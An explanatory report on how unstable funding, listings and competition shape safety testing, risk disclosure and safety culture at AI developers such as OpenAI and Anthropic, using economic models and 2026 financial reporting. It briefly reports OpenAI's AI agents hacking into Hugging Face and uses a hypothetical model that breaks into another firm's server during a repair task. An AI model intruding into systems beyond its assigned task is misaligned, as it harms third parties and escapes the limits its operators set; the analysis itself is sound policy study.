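# How funding instability shapes risk-taking, disclosure and safety culture at AI developers

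## How AI developers are funded and overseen, and what they can do about a risk

An AI developer is an organisation that trains and releases general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. These models write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some developers are companies with their own shareholders, some are divisions of larger firms such as Google, and some are small start-ups. Training a leading model takes enormous computing capacity, and most developers pay for it with money that others can withhold. Governments, courts and large customers can also help or hinder a developer's business, and their support, like the funding, can change within weeks.

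Safety work is the testing, safeguards, security and research that aim to prevent a model from causing harm. It takes money and time, and it may show that a model is not ready for release or that one already on sale has a dangerous flaw. Whether the developer tests for longer, delays the release or tells anyone depends partly on what each step would cost. Funding instability changes those costs. The term covers changes in how much money an organisation can count on, how predictable that money is and what conditions come with it.

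### Where the money comes from

Developers sell shares, either privately to a few large investors or publicly on a stock exchange. A private investor cannot take back money already paid in, but can refuse to join the next round or offer a lower price, and may pay in stages. When OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion on 31 March, it described the sum as "committed capital", a term that can include money not yet paid. Amazon had promised $50 billion of it, but according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing on a stock exchange or reaching a technological milestone. Public shareholders can sell in seconds, but they sell to other investors, so the company keeps what it raised. A lower share price hurts the company later, when it wants to sell more shares or pay staff with them.

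Customers can leave faster than investors. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and monthly subscribers can cancel at the end of any month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Businesses often sign longer contracts, but those that pay by use can switch to a rival's model as soon as it is better or cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because customers disliked several new versions of Claude while OpenAI offered a strong model. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter.

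Cloud and chip companies are a more unusual source of funding because they invest in developers and then sell them computing capacity. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion in investment, of which $80 billion came from Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI announced supply arrangements with both on the same day. Microsoft, an earlier investor, received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such a partner can decline to invest in the next round, perhaps months away, but the developer's compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over several years, mostly continue.

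A parent company can change a division's budget at any time, though large firms tend to do so once a year. Grants and donations usually run for a fixed term and stop if the donor doesn't renew them. They matter to research groups but very little to the largest developers. OpenAI did begin as a nonprofit, in 2015, with $1 billion pledged by its founders. By 2019, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, and it set up a for-profit arm.

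### Three kinds of instability

The simplest kind of funding instability is a fall in the amount raised. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sought as much as $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By mid-November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The company fell short of its plan but was not shrinking, since its valuation was still 47% higher than in March.

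A customer can also change its terms. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the US military to be able to use Anthropic's models without restriction, which would have required the company to drop its own limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. This account comes from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, which lists Anthropic among its financial supporters.

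Unpredictable funding is harder to see in an organisation's accounts. An organisation may end the year with plenty of money after months of not knowing how much would come or when. During those months, it still has to decide on hiring, testing and release dates. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 is a well-documented case.

### Anthropic's listing

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, which a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It said the sale would depend on "market conditions and other factors". Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation* and The Paypers (2026) trace how the expected valuation changed in the autumn, drawing mostly on agency reports of discussions among unnamed investors. The last row of the table comes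 from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Investors discuss a fair price | Up to $2 trillion |
| Later in October | Anthropic briefs investors on its results | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
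| After 5 November | Nasdaq 100 index falls 6.4% in a day | $1.2–1.3 trillion; some say $1.1 trillion |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Shares open at $111.50 and close at $97.17 | Briefly over $2 trillion; about $1.8 trillion at the close |
| 24 November | Shares close at $81.91 | About $1.5 trillion |

The $1.8 trillion valuation at the first day's close includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Based only on the shares that existed that day, the company was worth $1.3 trillion. Because the valuation depends so much on which shares are counted, the October figures are best treated as rough.

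Unlike October's drop, November's did not follow news about Anthropic's own business. On 5 November US technology shares lost $2.3 trillion in a single session, amid doubts about the industry's spending and an expectation that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would scrutinise data centres more closely. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that within days one investor was raising the possibility of a postponement and that a smaller sale was also under discussion. But less than two weeks after the crash, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above the $70 to $78 range it had set at the start of formal marketing.

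Reports of the sum raised differ in which shares they include. The $81.3 billion figure leaves out extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. They used the option, and Anthropic (2026) reported a total of $93.5 billion in its closing statement of 20 November. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price.

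The later fall in the share price below $83 did not reduce the money Anthropic had raised, but it does matter to the people who run the company. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and The Straits Times reported that some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading. The funding was also hard to predict. In the second week of November, anyone at Anthropic budgeting for the following year's testing had to allow for a sale of up to $100 billion, a much smaller one, or none for the time being. The price history does not show whether this uncertainty changed any decision about safety.

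Anthropic was not short of money while it waited. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to figures thezvi took from the prospectus. The business had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, as WGCU reported from the same document. Anthropic still lost more than $80 billion in the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of this was an accounting charge, most of it on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes those lenders become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

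Anthropic's net loss for the nine months through the third quarter reached $104 billion, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Megroppantak az MI-részvények, befékeztek a befektetők* (2026), while Sacra, an investment-research site, puts operating cash flow over the same months at a positive $6.6 billion. The company's "adjusted" results can also mislead, because they leave out staff pay in shares and certain charitable gifts. In the third quarter its adjusted operating margin was 11%, but without the adjustments it had an operating loss of $567 million. On any of these measures it had a long runway (the time an organisation can operate on the money it has), at least until its largest compute commitments fall due.

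### OpenAI's finances and listing plans

OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus but has not published one, so most of its figures reach the public through leaked documents and unnamed people. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second, and its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*. Jin's article for the newspaper, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, compares that loss with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, as Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* points out, while Anthropic's appears to be unadjusted, so the gap is probably wider on a like-for-like basis.

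Reports of OpenAI's revenue run rate conflict. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period, often a month, up to a year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds the revenue of the past twelve months. In August OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. In late September several outlets, including CoinGape in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Eyes $1.4T Valuation in $30B Raise*, put it near $70 billion. In October the *Financial Times* reported that it was $50 billion at the end of the third quarter in September, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) repeats that figure. One unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors both numbers, $50 billion as the current rate and $70 billion as its projection for the end of 2026. Perhaps someone passed on the projection as the current rate. A quarter with $10 billion of revenue fits a run rate of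 $50 billion better than one of $70 billion.

OpenAI's listing date has moved as well. In May the press expected it to list as early as September 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if business went well, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then ruled out listing in 2026, citing concerns about the pace and safety of AI development. He did so after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source software, that summer. In November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027.

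Altman's stated reason may well be the true one, but there could also be a financial one. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that by mid-September investors were offering to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion. A company that hopes for a better price next year has a reason to wait, whatever it thinks about safety. But waiting also delays one of the two events that would release Amazon's $35 billion.

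### Large parents and small start-ups

A developer inside a large company avoids most of this instability. Google's AI teams can draw on the company's income, and a one-day fall in the Nasdaq does not threaten their payroll. In June, the company was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). However, the teams depend on a single source of money, and outsiders may never learn if the parent company's managers move part of a testing budget elsewhere.

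A small start-up is in nearly the opposite position. One with $20 million in the bank and costs of $2 million a month would run out of money in ten months. Three more months of testing before releasing its first product would use up almost a third of that time, and the company could close if a single investor changed their mind. The same delay would cost Google or Anthropic far more money but wouldn't put either at risk.

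### Oversight and the four choices

Outsiders also influence developers through oversight, which means testing, inspecting, questioning or punishing them. The securities regulator requires a prospectus to include a section on risks. Courts and state governments can punish developers. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in the week of Anthropic's listing. Public testing bodies, such as the US Commerce Department's CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models and themselves depend on public budgets. Shareholders have limited say, at least at Anthropic, where the founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot overrule the decision.

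A developer that finds a risk can accept it, reduce it, report it or conceal it. Suppose testers find that a new model, when told to repair one firm's server, occasionally breaks into another firm's. The developer accepts the risk if it releases the model as it is, perhaps because the behaviour is rare. It reduces the risk if it retrains the model, adds safeguards, limits who may use it or holds it back. It reports the risk if it tells the public, a regulator, investors or the affected parties, often in the system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and known risks. It conceals the risk if it knowingly withholds the finding from someone entitled to it, so a late or vague report does not by itself prove concealment.

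These choices combine. A company can repair the flaw and hide that it ever existed, or it can release the flawed model with a full description of the flaw. Whether the model becomes safer and whether anyone outside hears about it are separate matters, and the pressures on them differ:

- A short runway makes it expensive to reduce a risk, because retraining uses up months of salaries and computing. Publishing the finding costs almost no cash.
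- In the weeks before a share sale the company may have money for more tests, but an ugly finding could lower the price. Leaving it out of the prospectus could bring lawsuits from investors later.
- The threat of punishment raises the cost of reporting and leaves the cost of retraining where it was. A frightened developer might therefore work harder on the flaw and say less about it.
- Political pressure can also push against reducing a risk, as it did when the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for its limits on use.

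Companies also describe their choices differently to different audiences. At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz thought the company had played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

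### Safety culture

The four choices arise only if somebody finds the risk and somebody else listens. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation look for dangers, speak about them and are heard. A cautious culture can be harm-averse, where people try to avoid causing damage, or blame-averse, where they try to avoid being held responsible for it.

Harm-averse and blame-averse companies can be hard to tell apart from outside, since either may delay a release or add a layer of approvals. The difference shows when knowing about a risk becomes awkward. In a harm-averse company, an engineer who suspects that the model breaks into servers runs more tests and puts the results in writing, because the next team will need them. An engineer with the same suspicion in a blame-averse company first asks whether anyone required the test, prefers a phone call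 to an email, and feels safe once a lawyer has signed off. Most organisations probably contain some of each attitude.

People who study or run AI developers hold four main views on how unstable funding and political goodwill affect these habits and choices. The first is that short or uncertain funding makes developers careless, because testing and delay are among the easiest costs to cut. The second is that plentiful money and rivalry are more dangerous, because money lets developers build faster than they can check their work, and developers that pause lose customers to rivals that don't. The third is that investors, customers and insurers reward care, so a developer that needs their money has good reason to be safe. The fourth is that fear of punishment stops people from reporting risks, however healthy the developer's finances are.

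## The view that short or uncertain money makes developers cut safety work

An organisation that has to save money quickly looks for costs it can cut without losing customers this quarter, and safety work is often one of them. People who hold this view argue that a developer with eight months of money left, or with a funding round it can't count on, has sound financial reasons to test less than it would with secure funding, even if its managers are neither reckless nor dishonest.

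### Why safety work is easy to cut

Much of the reasoning comes from older industries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes how industrial firms spend money on safety, drawing largely on conversations with safety practitioners. Some of the money buys equipment, such as new parts for old machines. Much of the rest pays for people's time (training, supervision, safety committees) or for lost production while a faulty machine is idle. Companies don't generally track this spending, so a cut may not show up in the accounts. The returns, such as less downtime and fewer lawsuits, take years to arrive, and because serious accidents are rare, it is hard to show investors what the money achieved. A firm short of cash may therefore turn down a safety measure that would more than pay for itself in the long run.

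Testing an AI model has the same features. It takes engineers, computing capacity and weeks of time that the developer could use to improve the product or serve customers. Suppose testers spend six weeks checking whether a model ever breaks into other firms' servers, and find nothing. The company has paid for six weeks of work and has no new product to sell. If it skips the test, it saves that money at once, and a rare flaw may not be discovered for a year.

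Outsiders also benefit from the test without paying for it. They include the firms whose servers the model might have broken into, which may not be the developer's customers. Rivals benefit too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research is underfunded because a developer bears a large cost up front and competitors can then use the results. He adds that a serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company can leave some of the prevention to others. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about shared benefits is standard economics. It applies to rich developers as well as poor ones, so it can explain why safety work starts from a low level, but for this view to be right, a shortage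 of money must reduce that work further.

### Limited liability

Under limited liability, a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest. Shavell (1986) argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people and companies have less reason to take precautions when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats causing $100,000 of harm to others the same as causing $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million.

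Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm that cares only about its average result, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it spends too little on care. If its assets equal a tenth of the possible harm, it will pay for another dollar of care only when that dollar prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm, and if its assets are small enough, it will take no care at all.

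That result holds under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives it a stronger incentive, so it may take full care even if its assets would not cover the harm. But he assumes that the law sets the standard of care at exactly the efficient level. With a new kind of AI model, a court would first have to work out how much testing was enough.

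Limited liability can also make a firm more careful. Trout recounts an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that precautions are partly free to a firm that an accident would bankrupt, because the money would otherwise go to the victims. In theory, such a firm could be too careful. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) shows that this cannot happen when a precaution only limits the size of the harm. The firm also saves this money only if the accident happens, so the saving matters little when the accident is unlikely. Shavell's original result is therefore the better guide for rare disasters, the kind that worries people most about AI.

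### Gambling for resurrection

A firm close to failure may not only neglect precautions but also start to favour long shots. Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and has $60 million left. If it closes today, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. If it instead spends the $60 million on a product with a 10% chance of bringing in $500 million and a 90% chance of bringing in nothing, the average return is $50 million, which makes the product a bad investment. But the owners would keep $400 million if it succeeded, which is worth $40 million to them on average, and if it failed they would be no worse off than if the company had closed. Economists call such a bet gambling for resurrection.

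Most AI start-ups raise money by selling shares and have little debt, so the example does not fit them exactly. However, venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything, so founders who face a sale at a low price can be in much the same position as the owners in the example.

Some evidence of this pattern comes from polluting industries. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024), a preliminary paper, reports that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as they become financially distressed. Dirty methods save money now, and the firm may no longer exist by the time the legal liabilities come due. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) and *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) also find more pollution from firms that are short of cash or nearing bankruptcy. These findings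 don't prove that the managers were gambling, since they may simply have run out of money for maintenance.

Fear of failure can also make a firm more careful, because its owners stand to lose future profits as well as present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect depends on how the firm is most likely to fail. If the main danger is poor profits, every dollar spent on care brings failure closer, so the firm takes even less care than it would because of limited liability alone. If the main danger is an accident, the firm may take more care than a financially secure one would. Care does not simply rise with assets when a firm is launching a major new product that will either succeed hugely or flop, as many AI start-ups are.

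### A worked example

This invented example shows how uncertain funding can reverse a decision to test. A developer will be worth $4 billion if investors fund it. If they don't, it closes without releasing its model and is worth nothing. A safety test costs $50 million, which the company must spend before it knows whether the funding will come. The test would cut the chance of an accident after release from 3% to 1%. An accident would make the company worthless and do $10 billion of harm to other people. The owners want the highest average value for themselves.

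| | Value to the owners with the test | Value to the owners without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Funding is certain | 99% × $4bn − $50m = $3.91bn | 97% × $4bn = $3.88bn |
| The delay lowers the chance of funding from 80% to 75% | 75% × 99% × $4bn − $50m = $2.92bn | 80% × 97% × $4bn = $3.10bn |

When funding is certain, the test is worth $80 million to the owners (2% of $4 billion) and costs $50 million, so they run it. When the delay puts funding at risk, they skip it because the five-point drop in the chance of funding costs them $194 million on average, far more than the test itself.

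The test lowers the expected harm to outsiders from a released model by $200 million, whatever the company's finances. The owners don't count that sum in either row. In the first case, they protected outsiders only because they had $4 billion of their own to protect.

A much smaller delay would have been enough to make the owners skip the test. If their chance of funding starts at 80%, they skip it once the delay lowers that chance by about a third of a percentage point. Uncertainty can stop the test even if testing causes no delay. If the chance of funding is below 62.5% whether or not they test, the owners expect less than $50 million of benefit from a $50 million test, because they may never release the model.

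If the owners had to pay the whole $10 billion, they would still skip the test in the second row, though by a margin of only $19 million instead of $184 million. In this example, limited liability accounts for most of the $184 million margin, but the threat to funding is enough on its own to make the owners skip the test.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that testing puts investors off. Some investors might see a delay as a sign of trouble, while others might pay more for a model that has passed a serious test. If the test left the chance of funding at 80%, the owners would run it, though they would gain only $14 million.

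### How managers behave under threat

Real managers may not calculate like this. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared theories of rational choice with studies of how executives think, and concluded that managers pay little attention to estimated probabilities, focus heavily on critical performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Such a manager might see little difference between a 3% and a 1% chance of an accident but care a great deal about missing the date of a funding round.

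March and Shapira later proposed that managers shift their attention between the target they hope to reach and the level at which the organisation fails. A manager who is below the target and focused on it takes more risk as results get worse, because a bold move could close the gap. A manager focused on the point of failure takes less risk as results get worse, because each bad result brings failure closer. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) explains and tests this idea, and *Aspirations or survival* tests it in four randomised experiments. In one of them, people focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it.

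Audia and Greve expected managers of small firms to focus on avoiding failure, because their firms are always close to it, and managers of large firms to focus on meeting performance targets. They studied when 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders expanded their factories between 1974 and 1995. When results were below target and getting worse, the small firms took fewer risks, while the large ones took more or did not change. This broadly fits the theory, but the sample is small and covers a single industry, and even one of the smaller shipbuilders had 589 employees.

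This is harder to apply to safety because the shipbuilders' risk was financial, in that a new factory might not pay off. A developer that cancels a $50 million test reduces its financial risk but increases the risk of an accident. Managers who fear for the company's survival might cancel both the daring new product and the test, because both use up cash. Managers chasing a target might keep the product and skip the test to release the product sooner. The test is at risk in both cases, but in the second the company also releases something dangerous.

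Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) offer a rival account in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, arguing that an organisation becomes rigid when its vital interests are threatened. Attention narrows, information travels through fewer channels, and a few people at the top make more of the decisions. The organisation then falls back on what it already knows how to do. Amabile and Conti (1999) apply the theory to companies that are laying off staff, and define a threat as something that people perceive as about to harm their vital interests. By that definition, a rumour that a funding round has failed could be enough of a threat to make a developer rigid.

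Threat rigidity predicts less experimentation, which could make a developer safer for a time. A company under threat might delay an unfamiliar kind of AI agent and sell more of what it already has. But its employees would probably report fewer problems too. An engineer who notices that the model occasionally breaks into servers has fewer people to tell, and those who could act are busy with the company's finances. The company may look more cautious from outside while its leaders are learning less about the dangers of its models. March and Shapira's account doesn't imply a similar drop in reporting, because it concerns how much risk managers choose to take, not what employees tell them.

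Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, much of it on individuals and small groups, and collected no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues still ask researchers to clarify which threats make organisations rigid, and in what circumstances, in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025), a review of the work that followed. So it would be unwise to predict from theory alone whether a particular developer would respond to a failed funding round with a daring release or with paralysis. It is a little safer to predict that testing would suffer, because several different mechanisms lead to that result.

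### Start-ups before the next round

The view looks most convincing for a start-up that must show progress before investors will give it more money. If a start-up has $20 million in the bank, enough for ten months, and negotiating a funding round takes four of them, it has six months to produce something to show investors. Three months of testing would use up half of that time.

Investors can easily see new customers, rising revenue or a better score on a public benchmark, but it is harder to impress them by preventing an accident. If a safety test finds a problem, the founders might also have to reveal it during negotiations or explain later why they kept quiet, and they can avoid both by not running the test.

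A company in this position is usually much more likely to run out of money than to cause a disaster. In the worked example, the chance of failing to get funding was 20% and the chance of an accident was at most 3%. Evans and Gilpatric's model suggests such a firm will take too little care. Limited liability adds to the problem, since $20 million would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious cyberattack. Trout also thinks young industries full of venture-backed companies tend to have overconfident founders, who would underestimate the danger even if their funding were secure.

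Some start-ups may be careful even when money is short. Cohn and Wardlaw, whose own findings support the link between tight money and injuries, note that a lasting threat to a firm's existence may force it to run more efficiently, which could also make it safer. A start-up with one product and fifteen employees may notice a flaw that a large company would miss. It may also need one big customer who insists on seeing test results. These exceptions are plausible, but they depend on the founders or the customer already caring about safety, and being short of money doesn't make that more likely.

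### Developers with plenty of cash

One objection to this view is that the leading developers are not short of money. Anthropic had a long runway even before its listing, and OpenAI was not about to run out of money when its agents hacked into Hugging Face, only a few months after the company's $122 billion funding round.

Even with older and much smaller figures, Trout similarly concluded that the inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem, and that competition probably mattered at least as much. He asked which developers could survive a bill for $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought large listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could, while many start-ups could not. In mid-2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and saw Anthropic as a possible exception among the start-ups. Anthropic has since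 accumulated several times $20 billion, though it has also promised large sums for computing capacity. Trout also doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

That is an intuition rather than evidence, but it does identify a limit of the argument. Limited liability still matters to a company worth more than a trillion dollars if it could cause a catastrophe costing many trillions. But this would be true even if the company's funding were perfectly stable, so it doesn't support the claim that instability makes developers careless.

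Defenders of the view reply that a developer's decisions depend on the money it expects as well as the money it has. OpenAI is still making heavy losses and must keep raising money to carry out its plans, and listing its shares later could also delay Amazon's $35 billion. If Anthropic had sold its shares for 1% less, it would have raised about $900 million less, roughly eighteen times the cost of the test in the worked example. Nobody outside the sale can say whether another month of testing would have lowered or raised the price.

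March and Shapira's work supports this reply better than the fear of bankruptcy does. By mid-November OpenAI had raised half of the maximum it had hoped for in its autumn round. If its managers regard that maximum as their target, they are well below it but far from failure. According to the theory, people in that position should take more risk, although the large shipbuilders Audia and Greve studied did so on only some measures.

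The reply does make the view harder to test. Almost every developer hopes for more money than it has, so "insecure about future funding" could describe any of them at any time, and any lapse would count as support. To be useful, the view has to make narrower predictions. One is that developers test less in the months before a funding round or listing than in the months after. Another is that Google's AI teams, which can rely on a profitable parent, are less willing to cut a test short than rivals that depend on outside investors. If Google's teams cut tests short just as often, a shortage of money is probably not the reason.

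## The view that plentiful money and rivalry are the greater danger

Google's AI teams have a profitable parent, but they might still cut a test short if OpenAI were about to release a better model. People who see plentiful money and rivalry as the greater danger point out that investors put up tens of billions of dollars so that a company can train a model as good as any rival's, sell it widely and begin work on the next one. If the company succeeds, it has more to spend on testing, but it also has stronger models to test and more customers exposed to any flaw.

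Anthropic warns investors that, because it uses AI to speed up its research, its models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Yet Mowshowitz, in thezvi, reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about rivalry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the danger. Its AI works safely with probability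 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by being less safe.

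Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses *s = µ/(en)*, or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

### Two teams, with numbers

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both begin with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.67 percentage points (0.01 divided by 1.5). The chance of disaster if it wins rises by one point, but it wins only about half the time, so the cut adds about 0.5 points to its overall chance of causing a disaster. The gain is larger than the added risk, so the team is better off making the cut, and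 the other team reasons the same way.

As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.75, a team that cut safety by another 0.01 would gain 0.5 points (0.67 × 0.75) and lose 0.5 points, so both teams stop there. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25%, but each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained from its cuts.

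More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A weak team then takes the fewest precautions, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but it keeps its safety level, *s*, no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it sets *s* at 0.2, because if it were any more cautious, the weaker team could expect to gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. That gives an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 52%.

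The table applies the model's formulas to two and five teams, with *µ* at 1.5 throughout.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Extra teams increase the danger in every column here, but they reduce it when *µ* is much larger and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the danger by merging, sharing discoveries or building trust.

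The percentages depend on invented values and don't measure how likely a real disaster is. But the model shows that teams can cut safety without any shortage of money. None of them can go bankrupt or has to pay for a test, yet they still take risks that leave them all worse off.

### What money would change in the model

The model does not include money, so the effect of money depends on what developers buy with it. If generous investors bring more developers into the race, the danger usually rises. Money that helps rivals catch up also leaves the leader less room for caution. But money could make the race safer if computing capacity came to matter so much that skipping a few weeks of tests hardly changed who won. That would be a higher *µ*, which always reduces the danger in the model.

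Real developers also differ from the teams in the model. They release one model after another, so a company that falls behind in March may lead again in June. Some own shares in others, which probably reduces enmity. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it and sells it computing capacity, so Google earns something even when Anthropic does better. But developers learn a lot about each other's models from public benchmarks and from customers. Their situation is probably closest to the last column of the table, where even two moderately hostile teams run a 30% risk.

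### New models and revenue

In the model, a team races for a single prize. For a company that sells AI, that prize is next quarter's revenue. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that, according to a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue. In the draft, Anthropic also calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

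More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This suggests that customers switch models quickly, and a customer who moves to a new Claude model within weeks could probably move to a rival's almost as fast. Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue without new models, since many customers would have kept using the older ones.

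Little in their contracts stops Anthropic's customers from leaving. They pay mostly for what they use, and the five largest provide about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Cheaper alternatives are also close behind. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about four months. Three months of extra testing would use up most of that lead. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them.

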